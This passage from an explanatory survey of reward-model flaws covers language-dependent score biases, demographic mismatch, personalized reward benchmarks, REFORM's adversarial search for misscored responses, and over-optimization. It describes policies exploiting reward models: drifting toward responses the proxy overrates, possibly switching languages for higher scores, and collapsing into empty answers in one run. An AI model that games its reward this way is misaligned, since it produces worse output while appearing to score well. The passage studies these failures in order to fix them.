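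*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found a different fault, which accuracy on comparisons does not reveal. The study gave four reward models the same prompts and pairs of responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. The models usually ranked each pair correctly, often more than 90% of the time, but their average scores differed by language. English scored lowest, and languages with less text on the web tended to score higher.

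Differences in scores between languages matter when a developer accepts every response above a fixed score. With the cut-off at the median score, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to about 43 percentage points. On safety prompts, one Skywork model scored 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones above the cut-off, although it ranked 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian pairs correctly.

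The Bradley-Terry model helps explain how this can happen. In this model, a bonus added to the reward of every Ukrainian response cancels out when people compare two Ukrainian responses to the same prompt. Such comparisons therefore cannot determine the size of the bonus, just as they cannot determine the overall level of rewards. The bonus does not change which response a greedy policy picks if all its options are in one language. If the policy can also choose the language, the bonus no longer cancels. Zhou and colleagues warn, without having tested it, that training might then reward a model for switching languages.

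This can't be the whole explanation, because grades from four language models prompted to score responses from 1 to 5 also shifted by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages, and those grades weren't fitted as Bradley-Terry rewards. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators tended to give higher scores to text they were less certain of, but language still affected the scores after they accounted for this.

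A separate cut-off for each language would help, but software would have to recognize the language of each prompt. When Zhou and colleagues put English text around Hindi content, a standard tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English. The lower English cut-off then applied to those prompts, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

### People whose preferences differ

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven older open reward models with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. The main test used 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle had each model score every possible answer, turned the scores $r$ into probabilities with $e^{r}/\sum e^{r}$, and measured how close these came to the share of each group that gave each answer.

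The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, tended to be similar across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle also told the models whose views to reflect and found no evidence that this removed the bias.

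The measure depends on the scale of the rewards as well as their order, because larger differences produce more lopsided splits between answers. A model whose scores barely differ would therefore seem closest to groups whose members are evenly divided, even if it ranks the answers differently than they do. This could explain some of the agreement between models, since groups with more extreme political views and certain religious groups were among the worst matches.

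Elle's results also can't show that a reward model matches a group's preferences poorly because the group supplied few labels, since the study did not measure each group's share of the labellers. To test that, researchers would have to vary the share while keeping the prompts, number of labels and network the same. If the groups want different responses to the same prompt, adding labels from one group would only shift the model's compromise between their preferences, unless the model also received information about the person.

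*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge responses by what a particular user wants. Increasing the size of the network did not reliably help:

| Model | Art and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 48.5 | 59.0 | 55.8 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 63.2 | 67.3 | 67.1 |

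The scores are percentages of responses judged correctly. An oracle check in the same paper was almost always right, so the low scores are unlikely to come mainly from questions without a recoverable answer. The scores are consistent with models that have learned general preferences but lack information about the person or fail to use it. The InternLM2 models may differ in training as well as size, so the drop from 7 to 20 billion parameters does not show that increasing size itself lowers the score.

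### Searching for failures and retraining on them

Developers can search for responses that the reward model scores wrongly instead of waiting for a benchmark to reveal an error. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to guide this search.

To find a good response with a low score, they start with a language model that tends to write responses people prefer. At each step it proposes the five likeliest next tokens, which are words or parts of words. REFORM picks the token $t$ that minimizes

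$$r(x,\,y_{<i}\,t)-\alpha\log\pi(t\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the language model's probability and $\alpha$ a weight that keeps the text readable. (The paper has a plus sign before $\alpha$, which would favour unlikely tokens and seems to be a slip.) To find a bad response with a high score, they use a model trained on reversed preferences and pick the tokens that raise the score.

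They apply the search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently. If a new version of the preferred response scores below the rejected one, or a new version of the rejected response scores above the preferred one, they add the pair to the training data with the correct order. They then retrain the reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs. The additions increased the training data by about 10%, from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

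To test the result, Pathmanathan and Huang altered responses by making them wordier, misspelling or capitalizing harmful words, or repeating harmful phrases. On average, these changes reduced the accuracy of the models retrained with REFORM less than that of ordinary reward models or models trained with RRM, a method that expands the training data eightfold. Capitalization was an exception, with slightly worse results for REFORM.

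Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed, going from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so both differences are within sampling error. The retrained models still disagreed with the labels on about a third of the ordinary pairs, so what the search had found was not the cause of most of those errors.

The reward model's accuracy depends heavily on how developers combine the old and new labels. When Pathmanathan and Huang took the original BeaverTails reward model and trained it further on only the new pairs, its accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell to 51.5%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Penalizing changes to the network's last hidden layer raised this only to 52.3%. Training on both sets together avoided the loss, so the network could represent the old and new comparisons far better than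 training on the new pairs alone suggested.

The robustness test covers a narrow range of failures. In the published examples, the responses the search found were wordy, misspelt or oddly capitalized, much like the altered test responses. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim robustness to every kind of change, and they say the method finds failures without explaining them.

In one of Pathmanathan and Huang's examples, a user asks how to attack a financial institution for profit. The preferred and rejected responses both describe methods of attack and score 3.28 and 2.08 respectively. A refusal generated by the search, with capitals scattered through it, scores −1.21. The odd capitalisation may have lowered its score, but the response originally labelled as preferred is harmful, so the reward model may have partly learned the mistake from the labels. The new pairs were labelled automatically.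 Pathmanathan and Huang suggest asking people to label them, which would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Over-optimization

Training a language model against a reward model also searches for high scores, and can produce responses unlike any that people compared. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of this training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model as the true reward, trained smaller ones on its labels, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell.

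For best-of-$n$ sampling, which takes the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, they found that the gain in true reward followed

$$d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The gain is greatest at $d=a/(2b)$, and more optimization after that point makes the responses worse. More labels for the smaller reward model reduced the loss, but the experiment could not show what happens with human labels, which may be wrong in ways that the large model's were not.

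Malik and colleagues more recently compared light and heavy optimization. With best-of-16 sampling, the average benchmark scores of 113 reward models correlated at 0.87 with how well the chosen responses did on other tasks. This sampling stays close to the original model, with a KL divergence of at most $\log16-15/16$, or about 1.8.

Malik and colleagues then trained a language model with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Its average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training, and DPO on the same preference data raised it to 60.3. Some reward models, with benchmark scores ranging from 49.8 to 68.5, gave results close to DPO's. But some of the highest-scoring ones gave much poorer results because they came from a different base network or had learned from different prompts. The effect of the prompts suggests that coverage matters, but the effect of the base network shows that it is not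 the only problem. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so their results would not reveal a later decline like the one Gao and colleagues found.

Labelling new responses doesn't always prevent over-optimization. In the run by Oh and colleagues that ended in empty answers, the judge had labelled the model's own responses throughout. The labelled data therefore covered the empty answers, and more labels from the same judge would have reinforced the error.
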